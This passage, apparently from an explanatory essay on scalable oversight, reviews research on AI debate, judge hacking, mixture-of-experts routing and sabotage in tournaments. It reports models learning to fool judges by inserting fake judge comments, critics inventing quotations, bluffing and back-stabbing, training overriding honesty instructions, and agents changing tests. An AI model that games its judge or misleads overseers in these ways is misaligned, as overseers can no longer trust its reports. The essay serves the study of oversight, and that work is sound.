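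The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. The result therefore shows more about what a debater could achieve by searching for effective tactics than about the usual effect of jargon or padding. The researchers prompted the models to use these tactics, so the study doesn't show how often models would use them unprompted.

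The findings for particular tactics and groups of judges are much weaker. Between 72 and 76 people saw each tactic, and the estimated shifts ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, none statistically significant. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a tactic sided with it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Recognising the tactic may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may more easily see bias in a side they have already rejected. The 88 were also no more accurate than the others, since a debater who pads a case may still be right.

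Speaking order seemed to matter more than the tactics. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so some of this difference may reflect how hard the stories were. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found an advantage for the second speaker when the judges were models. An overseer can deal with either bias by running each debate in both orders.

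It is less clear whether an overseer can rely on judges' confidence. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who saw debates and rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges, so an overseer could improve accuracy by discarding the less confident verdicts. The same rule would not have helped with the detective stories, where the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

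### Why do the studies disagree?

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In many studies, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only 50 per cent of the time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it preferred. On questions with no hidden article or images, that answer was right 84 per cent of the time, and a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be too. If judges were right after 75 per cent of debates, debate would score 25 points above the first baseline and 9 points below the second.

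In the same experiments, judges did somewhat better with a consultant than with a debate when the model had chosen the right answer, but much worse when it had chosen the wrong one. An overseer who mainly wants to catch mistakes might therefore prefer debate even if it lowers average accuracy.

The studies also differ in what the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues' model judges could only guess without the hidden story, so almost any accurate quotation was useful. Most of Carro and colleagues' model judges already knew the answers to more than 80 per cent of the questions, so debate had much more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge had all the information but could miss a mistake that the critic found.

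Debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Their weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did better answering alone than after a debate, while one judge of intermediate strength gained slightly from debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models try to settle their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. It beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger judges. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreed answer than to choose between two skilled opponents.

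People don't fit neatly on this scale. They knew less than the models about the topics in Carro and colleagues' study, yet they benefited from debates that misled Gemma. One possible reason, which Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024, is that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to the models.

How much a judge can check also depends on the task. A judge can check a claimed fault in a program by tracing the code, but a judge with no sources can't check a claim about American aviation policy and has to decide which account sounds more believable. The detective stories fall in between. In one, the culprit's heels had left marks in a carpet, while an innocent colonel had pockets large enough to hide a stolen necklace. Of the judges who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4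 of the other 16.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge before using them, to see whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first test requires problems with known answers. An overseer may not have any for tasks such as judging a research plan. She would then have to test the models on easier problems and hope the results carry over.

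## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Training a model to win debates, rather than just prompting it to debate, changes how it argues, because whatever persuades the judge becomes more common. Suppose a critic bluffs in 1 per cent of its critiques, and bluffs persuade the judge more often than honest criticism does. A researcher who tested the critic before training would hardly notice the bluffs. But if each round of training multiplied the odds of a bluff by 1.5, the critic would bluff 37 per cent of the time after ten rounds and 97 per cent after twenty.

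Researchers call this judge hacking, in which a model exploits systematic flaws in the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will lead models to find such flaws unless something prevents it. Debate could prevent it by having an equally capable critic look for the proposer's mistakes. But the critic also learns from the judge's verdicts, so it can hack the judge too.

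In an early experiment with encouraging results, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue about short stories that the judge couldn't read (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that covers this work, Michael reported that judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, and that no other method they tested showed a significant gain of this kind. However, the researchers assigned the answers the debaters defended, and half were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

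### Training a model against its own critic

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on competition mathematics. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both the proposer (which they call the generator) and the critic. The two roles share weights, so training in one role also changes the other.

The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout. Working alone, it solved 66.7 per cent of the problems held out from training. The proposer started slightly below this level and soon passed it, as a new model might surpass an older one that supervises it.

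As in the example of the date-sorting program, the proposer's reward is the fraction *r* of the judge's eight votes that favour it, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. If the critic writes a different critique of the same solution and only two votes favour the proposer, the critic receives 0.75. Training therefore makes critiques like the second one more likely, whether or not the solution is wrong.

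The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded right answers directly. They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

where *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge approves, and *FN* and *TN* are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85 per cent and its coefficient is 0.58. If the proposer then learns to fool it, so that it approves 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 77 per cent, but its coefficient falls to 0.24.

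| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the single-player baseline and training on right answers. The gain was only 2.1 points, based on four debate runs and three baseline runs. The researchers estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate really has the higher peak, but they accept that this figure is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

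The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak. This matters because an overseer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so doesn't know when to stop training. Debate reached its peak more slowly, partly because only half of the training went to writing solutions.

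The baseline proposer's main trick was to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer trained with a critic didn't learn to add these comments, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

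A model can use a trick like this on almost any problem. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, the model rewarded for right answers did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If so, a model could learn from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool how to fool it on many others.

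#### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critique helped more. With both, the proposer was almost as accurate as one trained with a critic and the ordinary judge. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge, which was already performing well.

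The debates themselves were less reassuring. With the weak judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it saw a reply.

Training also overrode the models' instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They had also told the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end. A designer therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep a critic honest if the reward favours dishonesty.

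### What does a word limit cost?

These results depend on limiting the length of the critique. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote long reports and won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge preferred long answers, but the critic also benefits from speaking second. It can fit its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

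Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. They tried limiting the critic's arguments to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate again.

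A short limit can also prevent critics from explaining real faults, such as an error that depends on how two distant steps of a solution fit together. Training would then favour objections that fit the limit, and the judge might approve solutions with subtle errors. The limit doesn't stop confident language from swaying the judge either. Critics still used capital letters to announce catastrophic flaws, and quibbled over whether a question meant real or complex numbers.

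A further experiment suggests that the judge is a large part of the problem. Elasky and colleagues found that a useful critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded directly for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may change too rarely, or be too erratic, for the critic to learn from.

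How much a dishonest critic matters depends on whether the overseer plans to use its critiques. Kenton and colleagues deploy only the proposer's first answer, so they mostly don't mind if the critic lies, provided the proposer gets better. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must argue the case regardless of guilt. But an overseer who reads the critique to decide whether to trust an answer needs a critic that sometimes admits the answer is right, and training the critic to win debates teaches it not to admit this.

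### How can accuracy rise while the judge gets worse?

The two outcomes diverged in a smaller experiment. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to school competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Debate produced a more accurate proposer than training on the judge's verdict alone, but a less accurate one than training on correct answers.

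In the longer version of the debate, though, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, which the researchers call a spurious-critique strategy. It also learned to "back-stab", first agreeing that the solution seemed correct and then attacking it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, showed a similar trend, but its accuracy took longer to decline.

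The proposer could keep improving because its training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose three quarters of its answers are right, and the judge approves 90 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct 82.5 per cent of the time. Once the critic has learned to bluff, the judge might approve only 30 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and would then be correct only 46 per cent of the time. A right answer still earns 0.25 more reward on average than a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, this difference would disappear and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

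Wells and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. They blame the bluffing on the rules of the game, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a spurious objection, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would make debate robust or just replace the bluffing with subtler tricks.

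Why the judge held up better for Kenton and colleagues is unclear. They point out that Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Critique length may also matter, since Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn (very roughly 550 words), while Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150 words. Giving the critic the last word can't be the whole explanation, because it also had the last word in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

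### Does the critic need training at all?

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to test debate rules without training a model. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, from the research group Arcadia Alignment, they generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and used a judge's scores to select among them. This is best-of-*N* selection, which draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If the system makes *n* draws from a pool of *N*, the output ranked *k*th from the bottom wins with probability

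(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is selected 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a random choice. For critiques, the researchers reverse the ranking to favour those that most lower the judge's opinion of the solution.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a weaker model that could answer only yes or no. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge favored most raised its approval but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this loss of accuracy, but selecting the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of task. A reply from the proposer helped with programming and logic puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

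This seems to conflict with the findings of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary debates with an untrained critic did no better than the single-player baseline. The results may differ because best-of-*N* selection treats each question separately, so the proposer can't learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. In training it can, and it can then exploit the critic's blind spots as easily as the judge's. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks that work across questions, which seem to spread most easily in training. They also tested only 28 questions in their main analysis, too few to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

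One of their examples shows how selecting for persuasion can affect a judge's assessment. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Both critiques they compare use the case of a centre with two neighbours, for which the program gives 6. The weaker critique also gave 6 and reported no error in this case, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59 per cent. The stronger critique gave 4 and called the program wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

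The correct figure is 5. The first two moves reach one neighbour and return to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour then takes three more moves on average. The stronger critique was right that the program fails in this case, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge seems to have rewarded the definite counterexample without checking its arithmetic. One case can't show how often this happens, but a critic trained against such a judge might learn to invent counterexamples for correct programs as well.

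### Do the results carry over to questions of judgment?

The experiments by Kenton, Wells and Gould and their colleagues all use tasks whose answers can be checked. This is common in research on self-play, in which models train by competing with themselves or setting themselves tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of this research, found few studies of tasks that lack a reliable check, which are the tasks where overseers most need debate.

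A judge can recheck a doubtful step in a calculation but has no similar test for whether an essay is well written. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones when the judge lacks such a test. Liu and colleagues showed that models prompted to use certain tactics can sway people's verdicts on detective stories. Training debaters to win would reward them for finding more such tactics.

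The researchers could also tell when their debates were failing, because they could compare the verdicts with the right answers. This showed them that the critic was hacking the judge and that a word limit helped. An overseer without answers would see only that the judge was siding with the critic more often, which could also mean that the critic had become better at finding faults. She could choose the limit using mathematics problems and keep it for other tasks, but a fair criticism of a research plan may need far more than 150 words.

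To study such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model in place of the right answers. The stronger model would judge the results but play no part in training. It could reveal mistakes that only the weaker judge makes. But if both models favoured confident criticism, both might approve of a critic that had only learned to sound confident.

In one respect, the mathematics problems may make debate look less useful than it is. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. So even after the critic exposes the fault, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. A judge of research plans, however, could reject a plan because of the fault alone.

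Kenton and colleagues mainly hope that debate will stop training from rewarding bad behaviour, such as a coding agent that changes the tests it is supposed to pass. No automatic test catches every form of this, but a critic could point to the line where the agent made the change for the judge to check. Debate training may therefore transfer better to this kind of judgment than to questions of taste, where a critic has less to point to, but the mathematics experiments don't test transfer to either.

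## Do competing experts inside one network check each other?

Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a gate routes each token to a few sub-networks. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as examples.

### How competition produces specialists

The design goes back to Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). A single network learns several subtasks slowly, because training on one disturbs what it has learned about another. Jacobs and colleagues instead gave several small networks, the experts, the same input and trained a gate to assign each expert a share of each case, with the shares adding up to 1.

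Whether the experts compete depends on how training measures their error. Suppose the right output is 10, expert A gives 12, expert B gives 6, and the gate gives each a share of one half. Earlier systems blended the outputs and measured the error of the blend:

error = (*d* − Σ *p*ᵢ*o*ᵢ)²,

where *d* is the right output and *o*ᵢ is the output of expert *i*. The blend is 9, which is too low, so training raises both outputs, even though A's is already too high. Each expert learns to make up for the others' errors, and many experts end up working on every case.

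Jacobs and colleagues measured each expert's own error instead, and averaged the results:

error = Σ *p*ᵢ(*d* − *o*ᵢ)².

Training now lowers A's output and raises B's. The gate also increases the share of any expert whose error is below the average. A's squared error is 4, B's is 16 and the average is 10, so A gets more cases like this one. B then learns mostly from other cases, and the two experts specialize.

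This version still changes B twice as fast as A, because B's error is larger. Jacobs and colleagues therefore used a third formula in their experiments:

error = −log Σ *p*ᵢe^(−(*d* − *o*ᵢ)²/2).

It weights each expert's learning by how well that expert does compared with the others. In the example, expert A gets 99.8 per cent of the weight.

"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" describes a test on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. Different experts specialised in different pairs of similar vowels. The mixtures of experts needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size, and were equally accurate. But the gate ended up using only two or three experts, whether the mixture had four or eight, though this did little harm on such a small task.

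### Routing in present-day models

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to much larger networks in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Their gate scores every expert but runs only the highest-scoring few, so a model can have many more parameters without more computation per token.

The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers, each with 384 experts and one more that processes every token. Six of the 384 process any given token, so the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. In the first three layers, a fixed rule assigns tokens to experts, so the experts do not compete for them. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 uses eight of 384 experts and GPT-OSS-120B uses four of 128.

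Experts in these models compete to process each token, but each layer then adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, weighted by the gate's scores. Jacobs and colleagues had moved away from this kind of blend.

### Early winners keep winning

Shazeer and colleagues found that the gate tends to settle on the same few experts, a result engineers call collapse. The favoured experts learn faster, so the gate selects them even more. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) explain in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that an expert learns nothing from a token that goes to other experts.

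Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the process to two experts. If *y* is the difference between their scores, it changes at the rate

*a* tanh(*y*/2*T*) − *γy*,

where *a* is how much selection raises an expert's score, *γ* is how quickly scores fade, and *T* is how randomly the gate chooses. If *a* is below 2*γT*, any lead disappears. Above that, even a tiny lead grows. With *γ* and *T* equal to 1 and *a* equal to 3, one expert ends up with about 93 per cent of the tokens.

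Collapse is also hard to undo. In the same example, a steady push of 0.4 in the losing expert's favour would have made it win if applied from the start, but isn't enough to reverse the result later. The model leaves out most of what happens in a real network, though Kiselev found a similar collapse in small trained networks.

The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven use. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, added this term to the training error:

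*α* × *N* × Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ.

*N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability the gate gives that expert, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four experts have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, by both measures. Leaving out *α*, the penalty is

4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08.

With equal shares of 0.25, it is 1. Training can adjust the gate's probabilities but can't adjust *f*ᵢ directly, because *f*ᵢ is a count. The pressure to lower an expert's probability is proportional to that expert's share of the tokens, so it is seven times as strong for the busy expert as for the others.

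Fedus and colleagues also limited how many tokens an expert could take. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and a margin of 25 per cent above an equal share, each expert can take at most 312. An expert chosen for 700 tokens would leave 388 of them unprocessed in that layer.

A strong load-balancing penalty can make the experts less specialised. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how they balanced the load across experts. The gate stores a pattern for each expert and scores a token by how well it matches that pattern. With the penalty, these patterns became nearly three times as similar to one another, because the penalty adjusts every expert's pattern on every token. The gate then has less information for telling the experts apart.

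### Balancing without a penalty

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed adjusting the selection directly by adding a bias to each expert's score when the system chooses experts. After each batch of training data, the system lowers the bias of busy experts by a small fixed amount and raises that of idle ones.

Suppose a busy expert scores 0.62 for a certain kind of token and an idle one scores 0.60. If the busy expert's bias falls by 0.001 after each batch, the idle expert's bias rises by 0.001, and the scores themselves stay the same, the idle expert overtakes the busy one after 11 batches. The bias affects only which expert is chosen, so the idle expert's output still has a weight of 0.60.

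In a model with 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 52 per cent more tokens than average with the penalty and 4 per cent more with the bias. The model also predicted text slightly better with the bias. DeepSeek-V4 combines the bias with a very weak penalty, which prevents extreme imbalance within a single text. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had found the bias insufficient on its own.

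An auction can also balance the load. Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, used an auction algorithm to give every expert the same number of tokens while keeping the total score as high as possible. Suppose two tokens must go to different experts:

| | Score with expert A | Score with expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Token 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Token 1 scores 0.9 with expert A and 0.8 with expert B, while token 2 scores 0.7 with A and 0.1 with B, so both score higher with A. Subtracting 0.3 from A's scores lowers them to 0.6 and 0.4. Token 1 then goes to B, where it scores nearly as well as it originally did with A, and token 2 stays with A. The original scores for this assignment total 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the opposite assignment.

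*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) shows that the bias method works on the same assignment problem. A bias acts like a price that changes slightly after each batch. Han and Zhong consider a full auction in every layer too slow. Unlike in an auction among agents, no expert sets a bid or receives the money, so there is nothing to misreport.

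### Why help the weaker experts?

A headquarters that takes money from strong divisions to support weak ones usually reduces the firm's output. Balancing is more like supporting a new division that needs experience, since an idle expert may be weak only because it has had little training. The experts in a layer usually have the same design, so more data could make any of them useful, whereas a weak division may be in a declining market, which a larger budget won't change. Balancing also makes use of processors that cost money whether or not the experts they hold do any work.

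Balancing the load across experts can still be wasteful. If a model's training data contains far more English than chemistry, giving each expert an equal share may send some English to experts better suited to chemistry. Li points out that useful specialisation may be uneven, although the hardware runs best when the load is spread equally.

Once training ends, extra work no longer improves an idle expert. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* describes how DeepSeek-V3 ran its 256 experts on 320 processors. The system used the spare processors for copies of the busiest experts and revised this arrangement about every ten minutes.

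### Why this competition isn't oversight

The experts don't check each other. The gate allocates computation among them, and experts in the same layer receive the same input but not one another's outputs. They are all trained on the error of the whole model, so unlike a critic in a debate, no expert has a separate reward for finding another's errors.

If one of the six chosen experts pushes the output in the wrong direction, another may learn to cancel the mistake. This improves the answer but hides the mistake from the overseer. Later layers can also correct earlier ones without the overseer noticing. Competition between experts makes a model better at whatever training rewards, including persuading a judge. If training rewards flattery, for example, the gate will learn to favour the experts that help produce it.

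The gate scores an expert from the token alone, before the expert has produced any output. Confident arguments therefore can't influence selection the way they can in debates and firms, but an overseer also has no arguments to examine. A record of the gate's choices shows which experts processed a token but not whether they processed it correctly.

### Does safe behaviour depend on a few experts?

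If a few experts produced most of a model's safe behaviour, an overseer would know which experts to inspect, but a fault in them would matter more. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) examines Mixtral, an older model that uses two of eight experts in each layer. Mixtral used most experts for both harmless and harmful requests, though it used a limited number clearly more for one kind. Siddiky concludes that the routing relevant to safety is spread through the network and doesn't depend on a fixed set of experts.

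Whether experts check each other may depend on the network's design. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that apparent safety experts were less visible in Mixtral than in two models with 32 and 64 experts per layer. In a model with only a few large experts, each may have to be a generalist. These comparisons rely partly on how often each expert runs, which is weak evidence about what it contributes.

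*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that deliberately moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. With the Qwen3.5 model, the method cut the score on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2 to 32.4, where guessing would score about 25. The general knowledge score fell from 82.4 to 77.2. RMU, a method that doesn't rely on removable experts, cut the biology score only to 44.1 but left general knowledge at 82.4. With Gemma 4, RMU did better on both measures, so it isn't clear that separate experts are the best way to remove knowledge. The developer decides what is hazardous, and the experts don't monitor one another.

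### Could competing modules make misbehaviour expensive?

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes a different kind of internal competition. Chai compares training from human feedback to a city without property rights, where police have to supervise every transaction. Good institutions reduce the need for police by making theft less profitable than trade. An AI system might similarly discourage its parts from misbehaving by making them lose resources when they do.

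Chai's system has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. Some links between modules are cooperative, while others let one module restrain another. For example, the system might make up a plausible answer because that takes less work than finding the right one. The knowledge module then detects a conflict with its stored facts and penalizes the adaptation module, which helped the system take the shortcut. The rules module likewise penalizes the exploration module, which generated the answer. Both penalized modules get fewer resources next time, so making things up loses more resources than it saves.

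People would still choose the modules, set the initial strength of the links and watch for drift. If the rules module's share of resources fell almost to zero, for example, the overseer should intervene. Chai accepts that the modules might settle on bland answers that avoid every penalty, and that the system would still need outside correction.

The paper reports no experiment. It relies on four companion papers, and Chai cites one of them as showing that the links adapt to the task. That doesn't show that the links make a system more honest, and if training can change them, it can also weaken a restraint that lowers the system's score.

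The argument depends on who measures the gains and losses. Suppose a module saves 0.4 units of computation by making up an answer, and loses 1 unit if the knowledge module flags it. If the knowledge module catches 30 per cent of false answers, the expected loss is 0.3 units, so the module still gains by making things up. The knowledge module may also miss the most important errors, because it can only compare an answer with facts it already has.

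A module that checks others also needs a reason to object. If it gains resources whenever it imposes a penalty, it has an incentive to report imaginary faults, as a critic in a debate does. If it gains when the whole system scores well, it may do better by staying silent about a false answer that users like. Chai proposes that each module's resources reflect its true contribution, but something has to measure that contribution. If a reward model does, the proposal has the same weakness that Chai criticises in current training.

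Chai's strongest argument is that fabrication damages the system itself by corrupting the knowledge it reasons from. This may be true of a system that stores its own false answers and later relies on them. But a system could tell a user something false while keeping its own records accurate, as a dishonest firm can keep a second, accurate set of accounts. The harm then falls on the user, and no module suffers unless the overseer finds out and penalizes it.

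## Do contests for rank or survival make agents behave worse?

An agent competing for rank can get ahead by doing better work or by making its rivals' work look worse. Experts inside one layer of a network can't make their rivals' work look worse, but agents that read and criticise each other's answers can. Economists call harming a rival's performance "sabotage" and have studied it in people for decades.

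### What a prize for rank rewards

Firms often reward rank, for example by promoting the best of several managers. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explain how this motivates people. In their model, two workers each choose how much to invest in doing well, which we can call effort, and luck also affects their output. The worker with the higher output receives a prize of *W*₁ and the other receives *W*₂. Each worker increases effort, *e*, until

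*C*′(*e*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*,

where *C*′(*e*) is the cost of one more unit of effort and *g* is how much that unit raises the chance of winning. Only the gap between the prizes matters, so prizes of 1,000 and 960 motivate the workers no more than prizes of 100 and 60. The employer needs to know only who did better, which is often easier to see than how much each worker produced.

But the gap also rewards sabotage. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, a narrower gap reduces uncooperative behaviour, so some narrowing is efficient. Suppose a unit of sabotage, *s*, lowers every rival's output by one. This improves a worker's chance of winning exactly as much as one more unit of their own output, so workers increase sabotage until

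*C*ₛ′(*s*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*,

where *C*ₛ′(*s*) is the cost of one more unit of sabotage. An employer who widens the gap to get more effort therefore gets more sabotage too.

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, work this out for three workers competing for one winner's prize. Effort costs *e*²/70, sabotage costs *s*²/20, and *g* is 1/120. If Δ is the gap between the prizes, the workers choose

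*e* = 7Δ/24 and *s* = Δ/12.

With a prize gap of 96, each worker puts in 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage. Each worker loses 8 units of output to each of two rivals, so average output is 28 − 16 = 12. Doubling the gap doubles all these figures, so a larger gap still increases output.

This depends on sabotage being hard and rivals being few. With five workers and nothing else changed, each would lose 32 units to sabotage by four rivals, and average output would be −4. If sabotage were as easy as effort, each of three workers would choose 28 units of both, and average output would be −28. The second case is worrying for AI systems because a language model can write a false objection as easily as a true one.

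### How much do people sabotage each other?

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the model on 336 students, in groups of four that played for 30 rounds. One student in each group chose how to pay the other three. In the main version, average effort rose from 24.9 under fixed pay to 37.9 in tournaments, and sabotage rose from 5.7 to 11.0. Output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0, because sabotage cancelled most of the extra effort. The students also sabotaged each other under fixed pay, even though it cost them money and brought them nothing.

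The instructions in this version called the two activities A and B. Calling B "sabotage" reduced its average level from 9.5 to 7.1. Letting all four members of a group exchange messages reduced it to 4.4 and raised output from 15.4 to 34.7. The groups that could talk also chose fixed pay much more often, so they avoided many of the contests.

People can also sabotage rivals by assessing their work unfairly. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) asked 160 students, in groups of eight, to address and fill envelopes for 30 minutes. The students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in the tournaments the most productive one also won $25. Everyone counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality, but in one version of the tournament these assessments affected pay. A postal worker also assessed the envelopes independently.

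| Pay | Envelopes, adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Envelopes credited by peers |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, peers' assessments don't count | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, peers' assessments count | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The tournament increased output only when rivals could not influence the result. When rivals could, the students produced less than under the piece rate. Carpenter and colleagues think output fell because the students expected unfair treatment. Only 60 per cent of these students expected their peers to report their output correctly, and the fall disappears once the analysis accounts for this expectation. But the researchers asked about it at the end of the session, so some students may have answered in a way that excused their low output.

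The students also found quality easier to misreport than quantity, since a low mark for handwriting could be an honest opinion but a false count is an obvious lie. They systematically undercounted envelopes only when a rival had produced more than they had, but they underrated quality even when the rival had produced the same number.

### The Hunger Game Debate

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behaviour in language models. They told the agents in a group discussion that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would "receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform". They also told the agents that completing the task came first. In each round, every agent read all the previous answers and wrote a new one.

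The smaller group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The larger one added six more models from the top of a public ranking. They worked on three kinds of task: difficult factual searches, open-ended research questions, and short persuasive essays on social topics. Another language model scored each answer for four behaviours, which together make up an over-competition score:

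- puffery, or exaggerating the value of one's own work
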